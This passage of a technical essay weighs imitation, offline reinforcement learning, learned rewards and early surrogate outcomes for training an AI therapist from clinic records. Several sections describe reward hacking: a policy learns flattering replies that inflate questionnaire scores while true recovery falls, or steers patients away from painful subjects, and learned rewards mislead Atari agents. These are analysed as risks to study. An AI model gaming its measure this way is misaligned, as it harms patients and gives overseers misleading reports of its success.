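| 0.05 | 86% | 14% |

In the last column, a small β reduces the weight of failed cases to almost nothing, which is the same as filtering for success. The gains in the middle column require a model that has pooled many similar cases to estimate how well each reply works.

Noise causes a different problem when outcomes are graded. An exponential weight grows quickly with the outcome, so the largest weights mostly go to cases in which the patient was lucky. The next table applies the weights to single cases in the example clinic, with β in standard deviations of outcome.

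| β | Expected gain over the clinic average | Share of total weight on the top 40 of 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 57% |

In the last row, more than half of the training signal comes from 1 percent of the transcripts, and a model could easily pick up irrelevant quirks of those 40 transcripts. Park, Frans and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in a simulated maze task when they used strong weights on a small dataset (*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, 2024). Peng and colleagues cap the largest weights, though they did this to keep training stable.

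Weights based on therapists' averages work better here. If a developer estimates each therapist's skill as the therapist's average times its reliability, then chooses β so that the weights vary as much as in the β = 1 row, the expected gain is 0.18 standard deviations instead of 0.05.

Park and colleagues point out another weakness relevant to conversation. The weights are always positive, so training pushes up the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones. Normally the actions in a situation compete, because their probabilities must add up to 1. But if every situation in the data is unique, a flexible model can memorize the one action recorded in each, and the weights then have no effect, as in ordinary cloning. Few moments in therapy transcripts repeat exactly, so a developer would need to stop training before the model memorizes them.

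### Joining the good parts of different cases

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data to look for the policy with the highest expected reward, even if no demonstrator followed it. Many of its methods learn Q by working backward, setting the value of an action to any immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. A program can then judge an early action by where it led, even if no recorded case went well from start to finish.

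Suppose that after four sessions patients are either engaged or wary. Opening A leaves 80 percent of patients engaged, and opening B leaves 40 percent. Engaged patients recover 70 percent of the time if the therapist continues with technique X, and 40 percent with technique Y. Wary patients recover 30 percent of the time either way. One group of therapists always uses A and then Y, and the other always uses B and then X.

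| Treatment | Recovery rate | In the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| A, then Y | 38% | Yes |
| B, then X | 46% | Yes |
| A, then X | 62% | No |

Copying the better group of therapists gives 46 percent. A method that learns values finds that A more often leads to engagement and that X works best with engaged patients, so it chooses A and then X, which researchers call stitching. Stitching works only if "engaged" captures everything about the first four sessions that affects what follows. If X helps only patients whose therapist prepared them for it with opening B, A followed by X could do worse than either group.

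Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived upper bounds on how far each approach falls short of the best policy. They assumed that the total reward of a case is at most 1, as when a case either succeeds or fails. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

cloning: (C − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C · S · H/N) + C · S · H/N

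N is the amount of data, S is the number of possible situations and H is the length of the task. C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do, and equals 1 if the best policy produced all the data. As N grows, the second bound falls to zero, but the first keeps the term (C − 1) · H/2, because more data from mediocre demonstrators only helps a clone copy their mediocre behavior more accurately. If C is 1, cloning does as well as any method can in the worst case.

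Therapists are far from optimal, so the theory seems to favor offline reinforcement learning over imitation. But it describes only the likely direction of the difference, not its size, because S is enormous in conversation and both bounds are too loose to predict anything about a real archive.

Kumar and colleagues also found that offline reinforcement learning has an advantage if only a few moments are critical and many actions are good enough the rest of the time. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must close its gripper carefully. Therapy may be similar, since therapists' responses to difficult interpersonal moments seem to predict their results. Training a clone puts as much weight on the exact wording of a greeting as on the responses to those moments.

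### Experiments comparing it with cloning

Kumar and colleagues tested their predictions with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps its value estimates low for actions with little support in the data. On three simulated grasping tasks, they compared CQL with cloning on the same amount of data. The expert data came from a program written to do the task, and the noisy data included failed attempts by a less accurate version of that program.

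| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Failed attempts helped a lot because they showed which actions to avoid and how to recover. But the reward was exact, so every failure was correctly labeled. On four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL did better than cloning on hammering (78 to 71 percent), worse on opening a door (79 to 86 percent), and about the same on the other two. Without tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on three of the tasks, and neither method succeeded on the fourth.

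Later work has been less favorable to offline reinforcement learning than the theory. Park and colleagues note that in practice it often does worse than imitation, and they ran 15,488 experiments to find out why. How a program turned values into a policy often mattered more than how accurate the values were. A method that adjusts actions directly toward higher value, with a penalty for actions unlike those in the data, usually did better than advantage-weighted imitation, and it did at least about as well in 15 of 16 settings.

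Adjusting actions this way suits motor commands, which can change by small amounts. For text, a third method in the same study is more natural. The program generates several replies from a clone and uses the one with the highest estimated value.

Park and colleagues also found that policies often failed in situations missing from the data. Datasets that covered more situations generally gave better results, even when the recorded actions were worse. This is a reason to keep the mediocre therapists' transcripts when training a value model, even if the policy mainly copies the better therapists.

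Cloning has also improved. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning with models that can represent several distinct actions performs about as well as many popular offline methods on standard benchmarks. On one hopping task, such a clone scored 71.7 and a simpler clone scored 52.9. Most of the offline methods scored between 57.0 and 67.6, though one reached 95.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more complicated method can't beat it, the data may not contain enough information to improve on the demonstrators.

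According to *ROVE* (2026), recent robotics systems increasingly use learned values to improve cloned policies with data from the robots' own successes and failures and from human corrections. A robot can collect such data every day, which a clinic with a fixed archive can't do.

Islam's classroom experiment, in which a policy sometimes overruled students' choices, also compared weighted imitation with CQL. Students in a computer science course used a probability tutor for homework. One policy imitated 244 earlier students, giving more weight to those who had learned more. The other was trained with CQL on the records of 2,716 students, with learning gain as the reward. The imitation group had higher average scores on all five outcome measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, in a one-sided test (p = 0.048). The analysis included 26 students in one group and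 27 in the other, too few to detect a modest difference in either direction.

The imitation policy overruled 28 percent of students' choices and the CQL policy 67 percent. CQL assigned worked examples 77 percent of the time and never assigned collaborative problem solving. Students in the imitation group spent more time with the tutor (1.5 hours, compared with 1.1), which could explain part of their higher scores. CQL did not produce a better teaching policy here, despite having ten times as much data and an explicit reward.

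### Rewards learned from rankings

A developer may know which of two cases went better without having a reward for each step. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward model from such rankings. The model gives every moment of a demonstration a score, r. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two demonstrations, the predicted probability that the second is better is

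exp(R₂) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the ranking. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy with the highest total score by trial and error in a simulator.

Learning a reward model from ranked demonstrations can produce a policy better than the best demonstration. If the better demonstrations in a driving game pass more cars, the reward model can learn that passing cars is good, and a policy trained on that reward can then pass more cars than any demonstrator did. T-REX, which uses this approach, learned eight Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, all produced by partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four.

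| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

Learned rewards can also mislead the policy. In Hero, the learned reward was a poor guide and the policy scored zero. In Pong, the reward model gave high rewards to long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the policy learned a trick that no demonstration contained, repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The trick also earned real points, but this was partly luck, because the reward model predicted scores poorly in that game.

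T-REX tolerated some mistakes in the rankings, up to about 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order on a simulated hopping robot. When people ranked the Atari demonstrations from video, they ordered 63 to 88 percent of pairs correctly, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

If the example clinic compared two patients of different therapists and assumed the patient with the better outcome had the more skilled therapist, it would be right only 57 percent of the time. Ranking therapists by their average outcomes over 40 patients would be right 81 percent of the time, which is within the range of the human raters. A clinic would have far more pairs than T-REX had, so random mistakes would partly cancel out.

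Systematic mistakes would not cancel out. Mild patients have better outcomes and also sound less distressed, so a reward model trained on raw rankings would learn to score transcripts highly when the patient sounds well. Since a policy trained on that reward can't choose its patients, it can raise its score by steering them away from painful subjects. Ranking cases by advantage instead of raw outcome would reduce this problem to the extent that the clinic has recorded severity.

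A second method, D-REX, needs no rankings from people. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first clone the demonstrator, then run the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions. They assume that more noise means worse performance, which gives a ranking automatically. They also prove a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward must beat the demonstrations:

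shortfall of the demonstrations > policy error + 2 · (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how much worse the demonstrations are than the best possible policy. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, and errors in the reward matter more in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the largest reward error is multiplied by 200.

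D-REX is poorly suited to learning from therapists. Adding random noise to a clone's replies would make them careless or incoherent, and the reward model would learn to prefer coherent replies. A habit that most therapists share would appear in the best-ranked transcripts and disappear as noise increased, so the reward model would learn to reward it.

### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Researchers have also tested these ideas on records of sepsis treatment in intensive care, where decisions are far more consequential. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a policy from many doctors' decisions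 across 17,083 hospital admissions.

The researchers divided each record into four-hour blocks and sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. For each group, the AI Clinician recommended the combination with the highest estimated value. They estimated that its policy was better than the doctors'. In a second database of 79,073 admissions, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

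Nobody had treated a patient according to the policy, so these estimates came from cases in which doctors happened to do what it recommended. This left little evidence, because a record could include up to 18 decisions over 72 hours. If doctors agreed with the policy 70 percent of the time at each decision, independently, they would agree throughout in 0.16 percent of full-length records, or about 28 of 17,083. The researchers' method could also use partial matches, but it gave them little weight.

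Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) discussed this problem of shrinking samples in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. They also asked whether such a system has all the information that influenced doctors' decisions, and whether it would behave as intended with new patients. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether its strategies were optimal.

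The finding about mortality is weak evidence for a similar reason. Doctors give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill, often because of signs that the database doesn't record. A policy that recommends ordinary doses will therefore match the treatment of patients who were likely to survive anyway. Sorting patients into 750 groups removes only some of these differences.

More recent work has addressed narrower questions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add one drug, vasopressin. In records from other hospitals, the learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 percent. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying were about a fifth lower for patients whose treatment had matched the rule. Hidden confounding could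 still explain the result, but a hospital can test one rule about one drug in a randomized trial much more easily than a policy that chooses among 25 options every four hours.

Islam's 2026 method stays closer to imitation. It learns from successful treatments of patients at risk of septic shock and uses the failures for contrast. In one case, doctors first treated the patient about eight hours after arrival, and the learned policy would have started seven hours earlier. One chosen case can't show whether earlier treatment would have helped. The main tests measured how well the policies predicted doctors' actions. Islam notes that a ranking of cases by quality may partly reflect case mix and clinicians' experience.

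Outcomes are harder to measure in therapy than in sepsis because a symptom questionnaire depends on what the patient chooses to report. In sepsis, a hospital can establish whether a patient is alive after 90 days, and a treatment can improve that measure only by keeping the patient alive.

### How far to move from observed practice

Imitating successful cases keeps a policy close to what therapists did. Russo showed that it also can't lower the rate of whatever the clinic counts as success, provided the success conditioning is exact. Optimizing a learned value or reward doesn't keep the policy close to what therapists did, so the policy can find actions that score well because of an error in the score.

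Suppose therapists give an ordinary reply 88 percent of the time, a helpful but uncomfortable one 10 percent of the time, and a flattering one 2 percent of the time. The true recovery rates are 45, 55 and 35 percent, respectively. Flattered patients want to please, so 65 percent of them report recovery on the questionnaire. The other patients report accurately. The table shows the results of training a policy on these reports with the advantage-weighted formula, using exact averages for each reply.

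| Method | Flattering replies | Reported recovery | True recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2% | 46.4% | 45.8% |
| Filtering on reported recovery | 3% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
| Advantage weights, β = 0.1 | 11% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Advantage weights, β = 0.05 | 40% | 55.8% | 43.7% |
| Always the highest-scoring reply | 100% | 65.0% | 35.0% |

As optimization becomes stronger, reported recovery keeps rising while true recovery rises slightly and then falls. A developer who sees only the questionnaires would choose the last row. Filtering does almost no harm or good here, and it cannot produce the policy that would help patients most, which is to always give the uncomfortable reply.

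Random errors in the estimates have a similar effect. If ten replies are equally good and the estimate for each has a standard error of 0.15 standard deviations of outcome, the highest estimate will be about 0.23 standard deviations too high on average. A method that works backward through a treatment can pass this error on to earlier steps. The estimates are least reliable for replies that therapists rarely or never gave, so a program that searches freely for high values will often choose them.

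One remedy is a penalty for leaving the data. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes a popular method that maximizes

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action, π(s) is the policy's own action and λ sets how much value counts relative to imitation. The penalty has a cost if the recorded practice is poor. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a simple task in which the best action is the point (0, 0) and the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). The trained policy stopped somewhere in between, even though the task was built so that the best action was known.

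Another remedy is to estimate values cautiously, subtracting more from estimates based on less data. Suppose one reply has an average benefit of 0.10 in 400 cases and another has 0.30 in 10 cases. Subtracting one standard error leaves 0.05 for the first and −0.02 for the second, so the policy chooses the well-tested reply. Other methods never estimate the value of an action that is missing from the data. Pan and colleagues instead refit their learned score as the policy changes, which requires a simulator.

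Penalties and caution protect against random errors and unfamiliar actions. They help much less with hidden confounding or flattery, which can distort estimates even for common replies with thousands of cases. In the table on flattery, the estimates were exact averages of what patients reported, so a cautious method would have subtracted nothing from them.

A randomized trial can deal with confounding, and also with flattery if someone other than the patient's therapist or the model assesses recovery. Copying the best quarter of therapists would gain about 0.25 standard deviations over a plain clone. If a new policy gained that much, a trial would need about 250 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting rare harms would take far more patients, about 8,100 per group if the policy raised the share of patients who seriously deteriorate from 5 to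 6 percent.

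## What does delay take away, and can early signals replace late outcomes?

When outcomes arrive late, it is harder to tell which replies helped, and some patients leave before anyone measures how they did. The results may also be out of date, and a developer who waits for them can test and revise only a few times. Early signals can make up for some of these losses. The most dependable is usually the outcome measure itself, taken sooner. Patients' ratings of the working relationship are moderately related to how well they do, while expert ratings of competence are weakly related or unrelated.

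### Dividing one score among 600 replies

In the earlier example of a 12-session treatment, one final score covers 600 of the therapist's replies. "Credit assignment" is the problem of working out which actions contributed to a result.

The simplest approach, Monte Carlo learning, credits every reply with the final score and averages over many patients. The averages are noisy because the score also reflects the other 599 replies and everything else in the patient's life. Suppose a certain kind of reply in session four improves the final outcome by 0.05 standard deviations. Even if therapists gave it to a random half of their patients, detecting the benefit would take about 6,300 patients per group, and the example clinic has only 4,000 in all.

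Temporal-difference learning instead predicts the final outcome after every session, then moves each prediction toward the next one and the last prediction toward the final score. Only one week's events separate consecutive predictions, so there is less noise. But the later predictions start out wrong, and the earlier ones copy their errors until the final score's effect has passed back through all the sessions. Suppose every patient improves by 1 unit, all 12 predictions start at 0, and the program moves each one a tenth of the way toward its target on every pass through the data. The first prediction then takes about 117 passes to reach 0.5, compared with 7 if the program moved it directly toward the final score.

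*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward. It also proves that the number of situations a delayed reward affects in Monte Carlo learning can grow exponentially with this delay. For a clinic with a finished archive, noise is the harder problem to fix, because reducing it takes more patients, while extra passes through the data take only computing time.

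### Return redistribution

RUDDER replaces the single late reward with a reward at each step. A model learns to predict the final result from the record so far, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If a patient's predicted improvement is 6 points before session four, 7.5 after it and 7 after session five, session four receives +1.5 and session five −0.5. The last step also receives any difference between the final prediction and the actual score, so the rewards add up to the true result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make learning faster, because the immediate reward is then enough to evaluate an action.

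In therapy, using changes in the model's prediction instead of final scores could greatly reduce the number of patients needed. Suppose the chance events that affect a patient's outcome are spread evenly over the 12 sessions, and the model's prediction reflects each one as it happens. The change in prediction over one session then contains a twelfth of the noise in the final score, and detecting the benefit of 0.05 takes about 520 patients per group instead of 6,300. This assumes the whole benefit shows up in the next prediction. If only half does, the number rises to about 2,100.

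On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. It also raised scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with delayed rewards. But RUDDER could play as many games as necessary, and the scores were exact.

Later methods divide the result in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward to each step so that the rewards sum as closely as possible to the final result. Another gives every step an equal share, so each of 600 replies in a treatment with a 6-point improvement would earn 0.01. A compromise fits the final result using a random sample of steps at a time, which is easier to compute.

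In therapy, the prediction model would have to learn from the same few thousand noisy final scores. It would also learn what predicts recovery, which may differ from what causes it. If a patient mentions in session four that she has found a job, the prediction rises and the therapist's replies in that session get credit for the increase. Averaging over many patients removes the effect of such luck but not of hidden confounding.

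A model that sees the whole transcript can also rely on the last session, where the patient says how she feels, and give no credit to the earlier replies that made her feel better. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". Requiring a prediction after every session makes it harder for the model to ignore the early ones.

Psychotherapy researchers have tried to link particular remarks to outcomes by hand. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) found only 10 studies that did so from transcripts, with 121 patients in total. Supportive and exploratory remarks tended to go with better outcomes, and controlling or challenging remarks with worse ones. Hidden confounding of the kind described earlier could also produce this pattern. The studies used 12 coding systems, none in more than one study, and the reviewers concluded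 that the question has no clear general answer.

### Patients who leave before the end

In the English service that Saxon and colleagues studied, 31.3 percent of patients left treatment early. Their PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.9 points on average, compared with 8.5 points for those who finished, and 12.2 percent had recovered, compared with 60.2 percent. Final scores for the patients who left were available only because patients filled in the questionnaire at every session. A clinic that measured patients only at the planned end of treatment would have reported an average improvement of 8.5 points, when the average for all patients was 6.8.

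Leaving out patients who left early also changes which skills the data measure. Among patients who finished, therapists accounted for 11.2 percent of the variance in outcomes, about twice the figure for all patients. Among those who left, the therapist effect was not significant. Completed cases may therefore be better for measuring how well therapists treat patients who stay, but they can't be used to measure how well therapists keep patients in treatment.

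This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a clinic uses a demanding approach with half of its patients and a gentle one with the rest.

| Approach | Patients who finish | Recovery among those who finish | Recovery among those who leave | Recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 50% | 70% | 12% | 41% |
| Gentle | 80% | 55% | 12% | 46% |

A value model trained only on patients with final scores would wrongly rate the demanding approach higher. Filtering for confirmed recoveries would avoid this error, because it counts every patient without a final score as a failure. Of all the patients who started, 35 percent would pass the filter with the demanding approach and 44 percent with the gentle one. Filtering becomes misleading if many patients leave because they already feel better, since it then penalizes therapists who work quickly. In the English service, only a minority could have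 left for that reason.

The best remedy is to measure patients at every session and use the last score available, although a score from session two mostly reflects how ill the patient was at the start. A developer can also give more weight to patients who stayed but resemble those who left. If 40 percent of severe patients and 80 percent of mild ones finish, each severe patient with a final score gets a weight of 2.5 and each mild one 1.25. This works only if the records include the factors that determine who leaves. It would be risky in a service like the Danish one described earlier, where only 23 percent of clients had both a starting and a final score.

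### Results that go out of date

An outcome reflects the patients, therapists and methods at the time of treatment. Therapists seem to change slowly. If their yearly trends in skill vary as little as Goldberg and colleagues' estimates imply, therapists' true skill five years ago would still correlate at about 0.93 with their true skill today.

Services can change faster. In the English service that introduced outcome-based supervision and group practice, the therapist effect fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent. A developer using records from before the change would overestimate the gain from choosing the right therapists.

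The mix of patients also changes over time. Suppose a technique helps severely ill patients by 0.2 standard deviations and harms mildly ill ones by 0.1. If 60 percent of the patients in the archive were severely ill, the technique would show an average benefit of 0.08. If only 30 percent of today's patients are severely ill, its average effect is now −0.01. A policy could adapt to this change if it took severity into account, but not if it had learned only the average effect.

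An AI model also goes out of date while its developer waits for outcomes. If the developer releases a new version every three months and follow-up scores take nine months to arrive, the scores are for a version three releases old.

### Four rounds a year

A 13-week treatment allows four rounds of learning a year if each round starts as soon as the last one ends. Waiting for a six-month follow-up extends each round to 39 weeks, which allows about one round a year.

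The earlier calculation for repeated filtering, which started from a recovery rate of 45.9 percent in the English service, shows what this costs.

| When the developer learns the result | Rounds in a year | Expected recovery rate after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after treatment ends | 1 | 48.0% |
| At the end of treatment | 4 | 52.9% |
| After four weeks | 13 | 62.3% |

The last row optimistically assumes that a signal after four weeks is as good as the final outcome. But the signal allows thirteen rounds of training instead of four, so even if each round gave only a third of the gain, the total gain would at first be about as large. Later, repeated training settles on whatever scores best on the signal, which may not give the best final outcome.

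### Which methods pay for delay

The methods compared so far differ in which of these costs they bear.

| Method | Credit assignment | Missing outcomes | Out-of-date results | Few rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everyone | No | No | No | No |
| One pass of filtering | Slightly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning values from an archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated filtering, or learning by trial with new patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

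Neither cloning nor inferring skill from behavior uses outcomes, so a developer can apply both to last week's transcripts. A single pass of filtering mostly avoids credit assignment because it copies every reply in a successful case, including those that did no good. Value learning tries to estimate how much each reply helped, so it has the full credit assignment problem. Methods that need new patients in every round have all four problems that delay causes, and they also have the most to gain.

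### How good an early signal has to be

A surrogate is an early measurement that a developer uses in place of a later outcome. In the example clinic, a therapist's average over 40 final scores has a correlation of 0.82 with true skill, the square root of its reliability of 0.68. A surrogate would identify the better therapists more accurately only if its average had a higher correlation with true skill. If the therapist effect were 1 percent, final scores would be much less informative, and the surrogate would only need a correlation above 0.54.

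A weaker measure may still be worth using if it arrives months sooner. If therapists' averages on this measure had a correlation of 0.5 with skill, copying the quarter who scored best on it would gain 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 from waiting for the final scores.

### The same measure, taken earlier

Online companies have studied this problem closely, because they test thousands of product changes a year in short experiments but care about the long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, and suggests that changes to chatbots raise a similar problem. The experts broadly agreed that it is often hard to find a better early signal than the outcome itself, measured early. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks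 would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

An early signal can more easily lead to the right decision than give an accurate estimate of the late outcome. A notification feature at Pinterest increased daily use by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent in the long run. The early result had the right sign but was almost three times as large as the long-run effect.

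The experts thought reversals were rare, but more common for changes to content quality. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Similar cases may occur in therapy, since a patient who starts to face something she has avoided for years may feel worse before she feels better.

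The equivalent measure in therapy is the symptom questionnaire at each session. A clinic that reads it too soon could learn little about its therapists. Saxon and colleagues estimated a therapist effect of 2 percent for patients who attended two sessions. At that level, an average over 40 patients would have a reliability of 0.45, compared with 0.68 for final scores in the example clinic. Above-average therapists were more than twice as effective as below-average ones among patients who attended eight sessions, and three times as effective among those who attended twelve. These are different patients, though, so the figures don't show how one group's scores change over time.

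Single scores also contain some measurement error. Saxon and colleagues cite a test–retest reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9, so about a sixth of the variance in single scores does not repeat when patients retake the questionnaire. Averaging scores from neighboring sessions would remove some of this error.

### The patient's view of the relationship

The alliance is the working relationship between patient and therapist. Short questionnaires measure it with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy, and almost the same correlation in online therapy. Only 2 percent of the studies found a negative correlation.

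The link between the patient-therapist relationship and outcomes is one of the most consistent findings in psychotherapy research, but a correlation of 0.278 corresponds to only about 8 percent of the variance in outcomes. Improvement may also cause some of the correlation, because patients who are already improving have reason to rate the relationship highly.

The useful information in alliance ratings seems to be the differences between therapists. Kadur and colleagues describe a study by Baldwin, Wampold and Imel in which therapists who formed stronger alliances on average had better results, while differences in alliance among patients of the same therapist did not predict outcome. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of 152 studies, also found evidence that therapists contribute to the correlation between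 alliance and outcome. A developer should therefore average the ratings over each therapist's patients before using them, as with outcomes.

A harder test of a surrogate is to improve it and see whether the outcome improves too. *Randomized controlled trial evaluating feedback to community-based therapists based on patient reports* (Connolly Gibbons, Duong and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which all therapists received weekly reports on their patients' symptoms, and half of the patients' therapists also learned how much the patient trusted and respected them. Patients whose therapists received the extra feedback improved more in daily functioning, by 0.22 standard deviations, and also in trust and symptoms. This is encouraging, but the extra feedback may have helped in ways unrelated to trust. The analysis left out 48 of the 233 patients who agreed to take part because they had no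 later score.

### Expert ratings of competence

Competence ratings would be a convenient surrogate for late outcomes because an expert can rate a recorded session within days. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, found almost no relationship between such ratings and outcomes. They warned that the averages should be interpreted cautiously because results varied a great deal between studies. A 2014 review of seven studies of cognitive behavioral therapy was more favorable. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, then reviewed 62 studies and separated those whose analysis accounted for which patients shared a therapist from those that did not.

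| Review | Correlation of adherence with outcome | Correlation of competence with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| The 2014 review, cognitive behavioral therapy only | Not significant | 0.24 |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignored shared therapists | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, studies that accounted for them | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The 0.03 in the last row comes from only seven studies with 517 patients, and its confidence interval, −0.15 to 0.21, includes the 0.17 in the row above. Power and colleagues point out that clinical trials train and monitor their therapists, which leaves little variation in competence to measure. For ratings of treatment integrity, which combines adherence and competence, the correlation with outcome was 0.15 in studies that ignored the fact that some patients shared a therapist and 0.23 in studies that accounted for it.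 Both correlations were statistically significant, but together they rest on only seven samples, and the studies defined integrity differently.

Competence ratings may be more useful at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome. But the most competent tenth of therapists had better results, and the least competent tenth had the poorest. A developer might use ratings to remove the weakest transcripts, even if the ratings can't rank the rest.

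The direction of causation is also uncertain here. The psychologist Strunk noted in an interview with Medical Xpress (2010) that patients who have improved might help make their therapists look more competent.

A German trial tested what happens to patients when therapists become more competent. In *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome*, Weck, Junga and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 67 trainee therapists and 114 patients with depression. Half of the trainees received five rounds of feedback based on recordings of their sessions. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* reports that the trial's therapists also had supervision at every fourth session. Rated competence rose more with feedback, but depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

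A developer who used competence as a surrogate would have judged the feedback a success. But with about 57 patients per group, a simple comparison of final scores could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The trial shows that ratings can improve without a large improvement in outcome, but it can't rule out a modest one.

### What the transcript reveals

Language measures are the fastest surrogates, because a program can compute them as soon as a session ends. Sentio University's *New Sentio Collaboration Study* describes a 2026 analysis of 751 online sessions at the university's own counseling center. A general-purpose language model scored how positive or negative the speakers' words were. Clients who spoke more negatively reported more distress on a questionnaire (the correlation between positive sentiment and distress was −0.31). Therapists' sentiment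 did not correlate with their clients' distress.

The study compared sentiment with current distress, so it doesn't show that sentiment predicts the final outcome. Sentiment explains about 10 percent of the variance in current distress, and its link to outcomes months later could be weaker. A model could also raise the sentiment score by steering patients away from painful subjects, as described earlier.

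Measures of the therapist's own language would be harder to exploit in that way, but researchers know less about which ones matter. *Uncovering the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* (Miner, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) measured features such as pronouns, emotional tone and speed of speech in sessions from 78 therapists. A therapist's language was more similar across two patients than it was to other therapists' language. It also helped predict the patient's diagnosis, with 72 percent accuracy compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common one, but it did not significantly predict severity. So a program can recognize a therapist's style from a transcript, but the study did not test which styles lead to recovery.

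### Combining early measures into an index

Several weak signals may work better together. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine them that uses two sets of records. The older set contains early measures and final outcomes. The newer one contains the early measures and which treatment each person received, but no final outcomes yet. The method has three steps:

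1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measures and what was known at the start.
2. Use it to predict the final outcome of everyone in the newer records.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the new treatment with the average for those who did not.

If the model is linear, the predicted benefit is the sum of the treatment's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight. Suppose symptoms at week four have a weight of 0.6 and the alliance has a weight of 0.2, both in standard deviations. If a new policy improves symptoms by 0.2 and the alliance by 0.1, its predicted benefit is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.14.

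Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California for which they had nine years of results. They hid Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using records from three other sites. Predictions based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters came close to the true long-term effect on employment.

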